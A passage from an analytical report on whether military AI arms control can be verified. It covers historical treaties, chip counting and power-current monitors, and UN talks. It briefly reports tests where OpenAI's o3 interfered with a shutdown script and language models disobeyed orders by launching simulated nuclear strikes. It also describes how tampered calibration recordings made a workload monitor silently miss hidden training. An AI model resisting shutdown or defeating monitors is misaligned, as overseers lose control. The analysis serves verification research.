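| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Possible with little or limited inspection: warships, aircraft, tanks | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 technologies, which gave 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They made all these judgements themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

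Anti-satellite weapons provide more persuasive evidence. The same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987. Hostility between them cannot easily explain why they agreed on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons in the same years.

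Most military AI belongs in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe put it. A model's weights look the same whoever uses them, and an army can turn a commercial model to a new task with new instructions. AI also has many uses in both the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector who understood an army's targeting software well enough to verify a limit might learn how to defeat several other systems.

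This placement has two weaknesses. First, Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, from their data. They describe AI as an "enabling technology", so much of it would probably have been excluded too. Second, they say the excluded technologies would have strengthened their results, since no agreements limit them, but they concede that states had little to gain from limiting such technologies. Some states may think they have a good deal to gain from limiting AI.

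"Military AI" is also too broad a category to judge as a whole. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence, unlike other military AI, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. This is only partly right, because outsiders would probably notice a site of the necessary size but might not be able to tell it from one where a company was training its next commercial model.

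A limit on all very large training runs would avoid the need to tell civilian runs from military ones. Coe and Vaynman raise a similar idea about the 1920s. Governments could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, but only by giving up cars and lorries. A limit on large training runs would require a much smaller sacrifice because it would leave ordinary AI products alone, but companies and their customers would still lose whatever the larger models might have offered.

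### Three treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage and guns of large warships but required no inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" if anyone built a battleship, and a French delegate thought that nobody could lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies might miss a little extra tonnage, but a fleet large enough to matter would take years to build, giving rivals time to respond.

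The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies at short notice. Inspections could have solved this, since the Allies had successfully supervised Germany's disarmament, but Britain would not accept them at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level", and inspections would have shown France that a British promise to defend it was worth little. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

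This fits both theories, but it fits Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons less well. Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the records they searched that governments chose to limit battleships because they considered them offensive. The limits restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them. Cheating had been pointless because other governments could see the ships, but this could not stop a government from leaving openly.

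The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when detection falls below the floor. The treaty bans biological weapons but provides no way to verify compliance. Civilian laboratories work with some of the same microbes, which satellites cannot see. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In the illustration, *t* would be close to zero, and the payoff from cheating would be almost 3.

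This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's prediction of no deal in such conditions, because in their model a deal exists only if neither side arms, so a treaty that one side secretly ignores does not qualify. Governments can evidently sign an agreement they have no means of checking, and they may leave it unchecked even after they learn of cheating. By 1991 the United States knew about the Soviet programme but still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons.

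The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles, because their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because inspections might expose American stealth technology and radar. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted no on-site inspections at all.

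The hardest case was a Soviet plant that made SS-25 missiles, which the treaty allowed. The first stage of an SS-25 was identical to that of the banned SS-20, but the second stage had different dimensions. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the plant's exit that measured the second stage inside a closed canister and revealed almost nothing else about the missile. Negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, and they agreed that inspections would end after a set period.

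Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much harm openness would do. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military more than they would endanger the country, so part of the feared harm to security that had blocked agreement was actually harm to the generals' reputations.

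The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It remains the best precedent for AI among the three because it solved a similar problem, in which one factory made both permitted and banned missiles that looked alike. But its solution relied on a missile's physical dimensions, which a sensor could measure through the canister. An AI agreement would need a check that reveals one fact about a model or a data centre and little else.

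### The case against AI arms control

Some critics think the real obstacle to arms control is politics, which even a perfect sensor would not fix. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means to get them. Michaela Dodge works for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote in 1992 that arms control between such adversaries must fail because states will limit only what they do not need.

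Skeptics expect any treaty to bind only the United States. American courts and officials would make companies obey it, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The United States would then learn less about Chinese AI than China learned about American AI. China would also gain from anything that slowed the United States, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

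Detecting violations might not help if other states don't act on them. The Allies knew that Germany was breaking the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but they lacked the will to stop it. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (2026) makes a similar complaint, that Washington avoids acting on violations in order to protect the negotiating process.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. This does not make the argument wrong, and the argument matches what Vaynman and Volpe say about the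 dead zone.

They want the United States to move as quickly as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and skilled people, rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that such advantages could last five to ten years.

Their point about enforcement is the most damaging. In the illustration, if a cheater loses only 1 instead of 6 when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 75 per cent, which is far above what the inspected state will accept. The best reply is that the United States could respond to a violation of a compute limit by starting to build again, without relying on allied resolve or a court. This would work only if it noticed the violation early, because data centres and chip factories take time to build, and only if a president was willing to declare the treaty broken.

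Arms control does not require trust if monitoring is good enough, so an expectation that China would cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement. The INF negotiators assumed that the other side might cheat. China's wish for an advantage is not unusual either. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), finds that policymakers have often sought disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A selfish motive is a reason to examine the terms closely, but it does not show that every possible set of terms would be bad for the United States.

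Wolfsthal (2020) reads the Cold War differently, arguing in *Why Arms Control?* that verified treaties reduced the risk of nuclear use and arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. The claim about the arms race is uncertain because we can't observe a Cold War without the treaties. But the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to destroy a whole class of missiles, even though they also wanted incompatible world orders.

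The proposed alternative, denying compute to China, also has a verification problem. Dodge and Hochberg say that compute cannot be capped, yet they want to stop China from obtaining it. They admit that enforcement is leaky, citing an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. A government that can track chips well enough to deny them to China has some of the tools it would need to verify a cap. If it cannot track them, its lead will shrink with or without a treaty. The two tasks differ, however, because export controls apply at the point of sale, while a treaty would also have to cover chips that China makes itself.

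They also describe a danger that both countries share. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. From such results they conclude that AI is developing, in their layman's phrase, "a mind of its own", and that controlling its spread is extremely important. They acknowledge that the tests were contrived, but anyone who takes the results that seriously has a reason to worry about going "as quickly as possible".

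Dodge and Hochberg are convincing about a broad treaty that would permit civilian AI and restrict military AI, because an inspector could hardly tell the two kinds apart. They are less convincing about a limit on something countable, such as the largest training sites.

### Conditions for a deal

Rivals have to want an agreement before anyone can verify it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that discussion of arms control tends to focus on technical problems, but that the first question is why adversaries negotiate. Openness favours a deal when the rivals share a fear of accidents, are at rough parity, have support at home, and are negotiating over a technology that outsiders can check.

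A shared fear of accidents, which favoured restraint in the RAND game, also makes inspection easier to agree on. Each state will accept more exposure to avoid the race and has less to gain from cheating. If the gain from undetected cheating in the illustration falls from 3 to 2, the floor drops from 33 to 25 per cent. Fear of the rival alone does not have this effect, since it is also a reason to race. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain a danger other than each other, namely challenges to their joint dominance that both thought could lead to war.

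Many scholars consider rough parity essential to an arms agreement, because a state that is behind will not agree to stay there. Vaynman and Volpe write that China seems unwilling to limit its weapons until it catches up with the United States. This qualifies Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants AI arms control because it is behind. A weaker state may welcome limits that let it catch up but reject limits that freeze the gap. Parity is unnecessary in Coe and Vaynman's model, because the stronger state can offer concessions on other matters. That may be possible in practice, but an American government would have to give China something valuable to get it to accept fewer chips.

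Outsiders must also be able to inspect the technology without learning unrelated secrets. Nuclear inspections work partly because reactors and enrichment plants are isolated from other military activity. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The later nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of civilian plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics objected to this gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a deal that covered the bases.

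Neutral inspectors can help if they report only whether a state is complying. Both sides have to believe that the inspectors are impartial and that none of them are spies, and the CIA's conduct in Iraq made that harder to believe. Alternatively, states can limit what armed forces do with AI instead of what they own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is much easier to observe than possession. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for AI, though they concede that a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

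A government needs support at home to accept even a safe level of openness. Gorbachev had to overrule his generals, and the US Senate's debate on the second SALT treaty centered on whether officials could detect Soviet cheating. Coe and Vaynman think such quarrels mostly reflect the tradeoff between openness and security, because without it a government could admit enough inspectors to satisfy its rival's hawks. The Akhromeev episode suggests that institutions also defend their own interests and describe them as national security.

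Companies would have to support AI inspections too. Before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical manufacturers pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The convention still allowed intrusive inspections. But chemical weapons had a narrow military role, so inspectors at a chemical plant learned little about the rest of a country's forces. A company that runs commercial and military AI in the same data centre would have both trade secrets and military secrets to protect.

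## What rivals could share or check without exposing their systems

A government that would never let a rival inspect its military AI may still be willing to share methods for preventing accidents, because these reveal little about how capable its systems are. Rivals have tried this kind of sharing with nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

### Coded locks for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, so a thief or a disobedient officer gains little by taking the weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them.

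*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares this episode with later ones. The United States shared the idea of the lock and the reason for having one, but kept the circuits secret. The idea alone was useful because the early locks were simple enough for Soviet engineers to design their own. The United States also gave up little by sharing it, since knowing that an American bomb has a lock does not help anyone destroy it. An unauthorised Soviet launch, though, could have killed millions of Americans.

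Later attempts went less well. The United States refused China's request for help with PALs in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not supply the locks, and Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. The United States did, however, help Russia with the safety and security of its warheads in the 1990s.

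Ding argues that complex safety technology is hard to share unless the experts on each side trust each other. By the 1990s a modern PAL was so deeply embedded in a weapon's electronics that engineers could hardly explain how to fit one without discussing the warhead. American and Russian weapons scientists had worked together enough to know what they could safely discuss. American and Chinese scientists had less time to work together before accusations of nuclear spying ended the exchanges between their laboratories in 1999. Ding's explanation is plausible, but relations between Washington and Moscow were also unusually good in the early 1990s, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of the scientists' trust from that of their governments' goodwill.

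Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on the subject. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held an unofficial meeting of experts at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier.

### What the AI equivalents would give away

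RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL precedent to AI. It warns that help meant to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable, so the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management protocols and incident reports.

Test methods are probably the easiest to share. A government could publish a test of whether an AI agent tries to leave the network it is confined to, and keep its own models' scores secret. Rivals could run the test themselves. But a full list of a state's tests might suggest what it has forgotten to test for.

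Accident reports would need more editing before rivals could share them. A state could report that a model produced false supply figures when a data feed failed, and that engineers have since changed it to stop and alert an operator. If the state also named the system and the input that triggered the error, an enemy would know how to cause the accident again.

Announcing rules on human approval is the closest equivalent to the PAL speech. A state can say that two officers must approve any strike an AI system recommends, and explain why. It would want to keep secret how long the officers have to decide and what happens if they lose contact with headquarters, because an attacker could exploit both.

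Some safety methods are more like the later PALs. Researchers are developing tools that examine a model's internal workings for signs of what it has learned. Engineers might have to work on a rival's models to help it use such tools well, and neither government is likely to allow that.

Sharing is also limited because a state can recommend a precaution without taking it. Its rivals need some way to check whether it follows its own advice.

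### From a declaration to a check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe how such checks might work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A state or company would first declare which large computing clusters it owns and what it has used them for, including the models, data and code. It would make the more sensitive declarations through protected computers, so that inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it. Inspectors would then try to answer four questions:

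- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do something else?
- Does the state have large clusters that it has not declared?

A state that cheats will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, it can hide a cluster and face only a 20 per cent risk of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend up to six largely independent layers of checks. If six fully independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it about 5 per cent of the time (0.6⁶). In practice they would miss it more often, because the layers would not be fully independent. A state that can hide a site from satellites can probably also staff it with loyal people.

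| Method | What it could establish | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Declared chips are where they should be | Exists |
| Satellite images, customs and electricity records | Large undeclared sites or shipments | Exists, but imprecise |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | Exists in other fields; effectiveness unclear |
| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is | Proposed; needs engineering but little new science |
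| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Whether the chip does only its declared work | Prototype |
| Recorder on a data centre's outside connection | Evidence of what went in and out | Proposed |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether a model was trained as declared | Proposed; needs more research |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | Proposed; needs new hardware |
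| Confidential tests | Whether a model passes an agreed test | Pilot, on hardware that may be hackable |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature.

### Counting chips

Inspectors would start with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors check each chip's unique identifier, look for tampering and compare the site's electricity use with the amount its declared chips should need.

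Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips that each use 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. At full load the site should draw 150 megawatts. A reading of 180 megawatts would leave 30 megawatts unexplained, enough for 20,000 more chips. But if the estimate could be wrong by 3 per cent, the state could hide 3,000 chips, which is a large cluster by Baker and colleagues' definition.

A registry could track chips from the factory onwards. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors would have few places to start. The registry would still miss chips bought or smuggled before it began.

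Rivals could also check roughly where each other's chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. If the owner forwards the number to a chip elsewhere, the reply only takes longer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The result would show that a chip had not left the country, without revealing what it was used for.

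### Checking what the chips did

A chip draws current differently when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an inspector could use this difference to catch hidden training. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip.

The operator declares that the chip will only run a finished model or stand idle. A program learns what this permitted work looks like from recordings of the chip's electrical current, with no examples of training, and raises an alarm when the current looks different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even under any of five disguises, such as alternating training with permitted work. In continuous monitoring on a separate day, it detected all 188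 hidden bursts of training, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method's weak point is that inspectors have to make the recordings on the operator's own chip, and the operator could secretly train a model at the same time. The program learns from one set of recordings, and a second set determines how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches in the second set, the program stopped detecting the best-hidden training. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The program still detected undisguised training, so a trial run of that would not have exposed the fault either.

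Other researchers have tried teaching software to recognise training itself. Kimpson reports that two 2026 studies reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy this way, but that detection fell to between 43 and 88 per cent when the training was disguised in a way the software had not seen. One team brought detection back to at least 98 per cent by adding another test. Kimpson's own experiment did not include that disguise.

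Monitoring a data centre is also very different from monitoring one chip running a tiny model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run needs many at once, but nobody has shown how well that works. An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared, so an undeclared weather simulation would set it off too.

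Inspectors could also check the training that a developer declares. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 would expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The inspectors would have to do this with the real model, so both sides would need a computer that neither could secretly control.

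*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record all the traffic without exposing the operator's secrets, providing raw evidence for checking the operator's declarations about its work. Rivals would still have to judge separately whether the declared work was allowed.

A meter inside each chip could provide a more direct check. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its own operations, but the company designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years before enough chips have them. If chipmakers started in January 2027, a treaty could rely on the meters between mid-2032 and 2035.

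A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses this delay by requiring owners to switch off chips when inspectors cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off, which is simple because any inspector can recognise a chip without power. Legitimate users would also lose the use of those chips, which makes governments less likely to sign.

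### Testing a model without seeing it

The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile plant revealed one dimension of a missile and almost nothing else. The nearest equivalent for AI is confidential computing, which uses security features inside a chip to keep data secret even from the chip's owner.

Both sides first read and approve a short testing program. The developer then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both in encrypted form. The chip decrypts them only for the approved program, which runs the test and releases a signed result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The inspectors never see the model, and the developer cannot prepare answers because it never sees the questions.

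The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Those three organisations were cooperating, whereas two rival states would each suspect the other of attacking the chip. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break into current versions. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older security feature. Ansari also found that the versions for AI chips could not yet protect work spread over several chips, as the largest models require. Another problem is that one of the rivals, or one of its companies, may have designed the chip.

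Even a secure test could reveal too much if inspectors could repeat it freely. Results for a thousand camouflage patterns, for example, would show an enemy how to fool a drone's image classifier. The parties would therefore have to limit what inspectors could test and how many tests they could run.

### A pledge that no AI can order a nuclear launch

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Suppose two of them went further and agreed to let inspectors check that no AI system could order a launch.

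Counting chips would be useless for finding a model that recommends or orders a launch, because it could run on one server in a bunker, far below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods can track. Testing the model would not settle much either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders. Some models escalated suddenly, and in a later set of tests some disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. These were games with older commercial models, so they are weak evidence of how a real command system would behave. But Fujimoto and Benz are right that nobody can yet verify in advance that an advanced model will not make such a decision.

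If the pledge limited models' authority rather than their behaviour, inspectors would not need to predict what a model might decide, because no model would have the means to carry out its decision.

An inspector could see much of how people control a launch. The host could show written launch procedures and let the inspector watch an exercise in which two officers receive an order, check it and turn their keys. It could open a launch console and show that the final circuit closes only when somebody moves a switch by hand. It could show that the weapon needs a code that officers keep on paper in a safe.

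Much of this could change the next day. A technician could connect a computer to the switch, an officer could store the code in a database, or the government could secretly authorize automatic launch if its leaders stop responding. None of these steps requires a building or a shipment that a satellite might detect. Seals on the console might reveal a new cable there, but not one added elsewhere in the network.

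The host would also refuse to show some of what matters most, including the codes, the routes by which orders travel, the software that interprets warnings of an attack, and the plan for what happens if an enemy kills the leadership. An enemy who knew these things might be able to block a retaliatory strike. Without seeing them, the inspector could confirm that one route to a launch required a person but could not rule out other routes.

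A state could keep the pledge and still let a machine make the decision in practice. In September 1983, Soviet satellites and computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The computers had no authority to launch anything, so the system would have complied with the pledge. The safeguard was Petrov's willingness to doubt it. An officer with four minutes to decide may not be as willing to doubt an AI summary that looks certain.

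Even so, the pledge could be worth making. A government gains little by cheating unless it fears that an attack could destroy its forces before anyone could respond, and it too wants to avoid a war started by a faulty program. As the previous section's example showed, an agreement needs less inspection when states have less to gain by cheating. The two governments could also exchange designs for switches and procedures that keep computers out of the final step, much as McNaughton described the PAL. This might make both safer, even though neither would learn whether the other had adopted them everywhere.

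### Small computers, falling costs and software updates

Methods for checking frontier AI do not cover much of the AI that armies use. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. An army can train an image classifier for a drone on a modest cluster and run it on the drone, so a limit on the largest training runs would not affect it.

Large projects can also shrink. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a given model every year, and that chips double in speed every two years. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in two years and about 156 in four. *The Manhattan Trap*'s claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to recognise therefore depends on how long such a project stays expensive. Developers can also divide the work between distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups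 have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) over ordinary internet connections, though these models are far smaller than frontier models.

Negotiators could lower the limit on training computation as costs fell, but inspectors would then have to visit more and more ordinary businesses. Developers can also get around any limit by cheaply adapting an existing large model, training a small model to imitate a large one, or using more computation for each answer instead of for training.

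Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. This is a modest aim, but it would still give two rivals some warning.

Updates are the hardest problem for military systems already in use. Inspectors could record a model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, but armies change their models constantly. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, so inspectors would have to repeat their tests about as often. The fingerprint would also stay the same if someone changed only the model's instructions, for example by removing a rule to wait for human approval.

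### Should AI researchers lead?

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in their own names. In a position paper presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, they argue that arms control reduced the danger from nuclear weapons, but that diplomats and inspectors are not ready for AI. AI researchers, they argue, must therefore take a leading role in the research that arms control now needs.

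Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. For example, they told banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s partly by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and diplomats are unlikely to invent one. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define dangerous capabilities precisely, build tools to verify limits on them, and study how rivals' AI systems might cooperate and how people gradually lose control of military decisions.

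Kimpson's experiment strongly supports this part of their case. A negotiator might have accepted a silent alarm as proof of compliance, but it took someone who understood the software to show that the alarm could also be silent because the operator had corrupted the recordings.

Fujimoto and Benz make a weaker case for limiting compute for military AI only, which they suggest in order to spare civilian developers. Inspectors would have to tell military computing from civilian computing, and the difficulty of doing that is what makes AI so hard to verify. The proposal also rests on the hypothesis that military risk rises more closely with compute than risk in general does. They offer no evidence for this and call for research to test it. Drones that run on small computers are a reason to doubt it.

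They also claim that no arms agreement could realistically be enforced if governments used today's models to help make decisions. This goes too far, because a satellite could still count missile silos even if AI had advised the government that built them. They give Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a prominent example of arms control, although it relies on threats of sabotage rather than an agreement.

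The obstacle to verification may be political rather than technical. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that a verification regime for biological weapons has been politically out of reach for decades. They also mention New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads and expired in February 2026, although both countries knew how to count them. They argue that such setbacks make the risks more urgent, which is true but gives neither government a new reason to admit inspectors.

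The paper says little about how researchers would get past the secrecy around military AI. Even without access to military systems, they could build prototypes on civilian chips and attack them, as Kimpson did. If two governments ever wanted an agreement, they would then at least know which methods had withstood the attacks.

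## What governments have disclosed and agreed

No government has yet agreed to limit its military AI or to let a rival inspect it. Governments have instead published principles, promised to keep people in control and set up talks. They can do all of this without revealing how well any of their systems work, so even a fairly long record of such steps is weak evidence of restraint.

### The American declaration of 2023

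The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, test systems throughout their working lives, and train the people who use them. They also promise that senior officials will oversee the riskiest uses and that staff will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

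The declaration has no legal force and requires little disclosure. States promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and each decides for itself what is appropriate. The methods and data behind a system have to be open to checking, but only by the state's own defence staff.

The first version also included a clause that states should keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this clause, the most specific promise in the text, from the version that other countries joined in November 2023.

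The declaration appears to have changed little, if anything, in the United States, because the Pentagon already had ethical principles for AI and a directive on autonomous weapons. The directive is public and requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. A rival can learn more about American decisions from the directive than from the declaration. But the directive is policy, not law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

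### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which is not legally binding. Neither disclosed anything about its warning systems or launch procedures.

The Lima pledge is narrower than the policy the United States adopted in 2022, which keeps a person involved in both informing and carrying out the president's decision. The Lima wording would allow software to interpret radar data and recommend a launch, provided a person made the final choice. Neither country was publicly planning to let a machine make that choice, so the statement probably changed neither country's behaviour. Xi did endorse a standard that China had not previously accepted in a joint statement with the United States.

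### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution, which is a recommendation, affirms that international law applies to military AI. It asks governments to send the secretary-general their views, but not facts about their systems. A follow-up in 2025 arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva.

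In 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia opposed it. The United States had already made much the same promise about human control on its own, so it probably objected to other states setting the terms.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Since 2014, its parties have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

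Its review conference in November 2026 was meant to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate one within a year. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, most states at the conference wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

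Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia among the opponents. Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against the one in 2025.

China's position has long been unclear. In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by several features, including that they cannot be switched off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would still allow almost everything they are building.

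Under the new mandate, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, which would have been a modest form of disclosure.

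Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for an instrument at a General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto. Campaigners against landmines took a similar route in the 1990s, leaving the CCW to pursue a separate treaty. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major military powers might stigmatise the weapons, but its members could also come to leave it if they feared an attack.

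### A Coruña, February 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of the texts is binding.

| Summit | Text | States that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general appeal for responsible use | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 | Yes | No |
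| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

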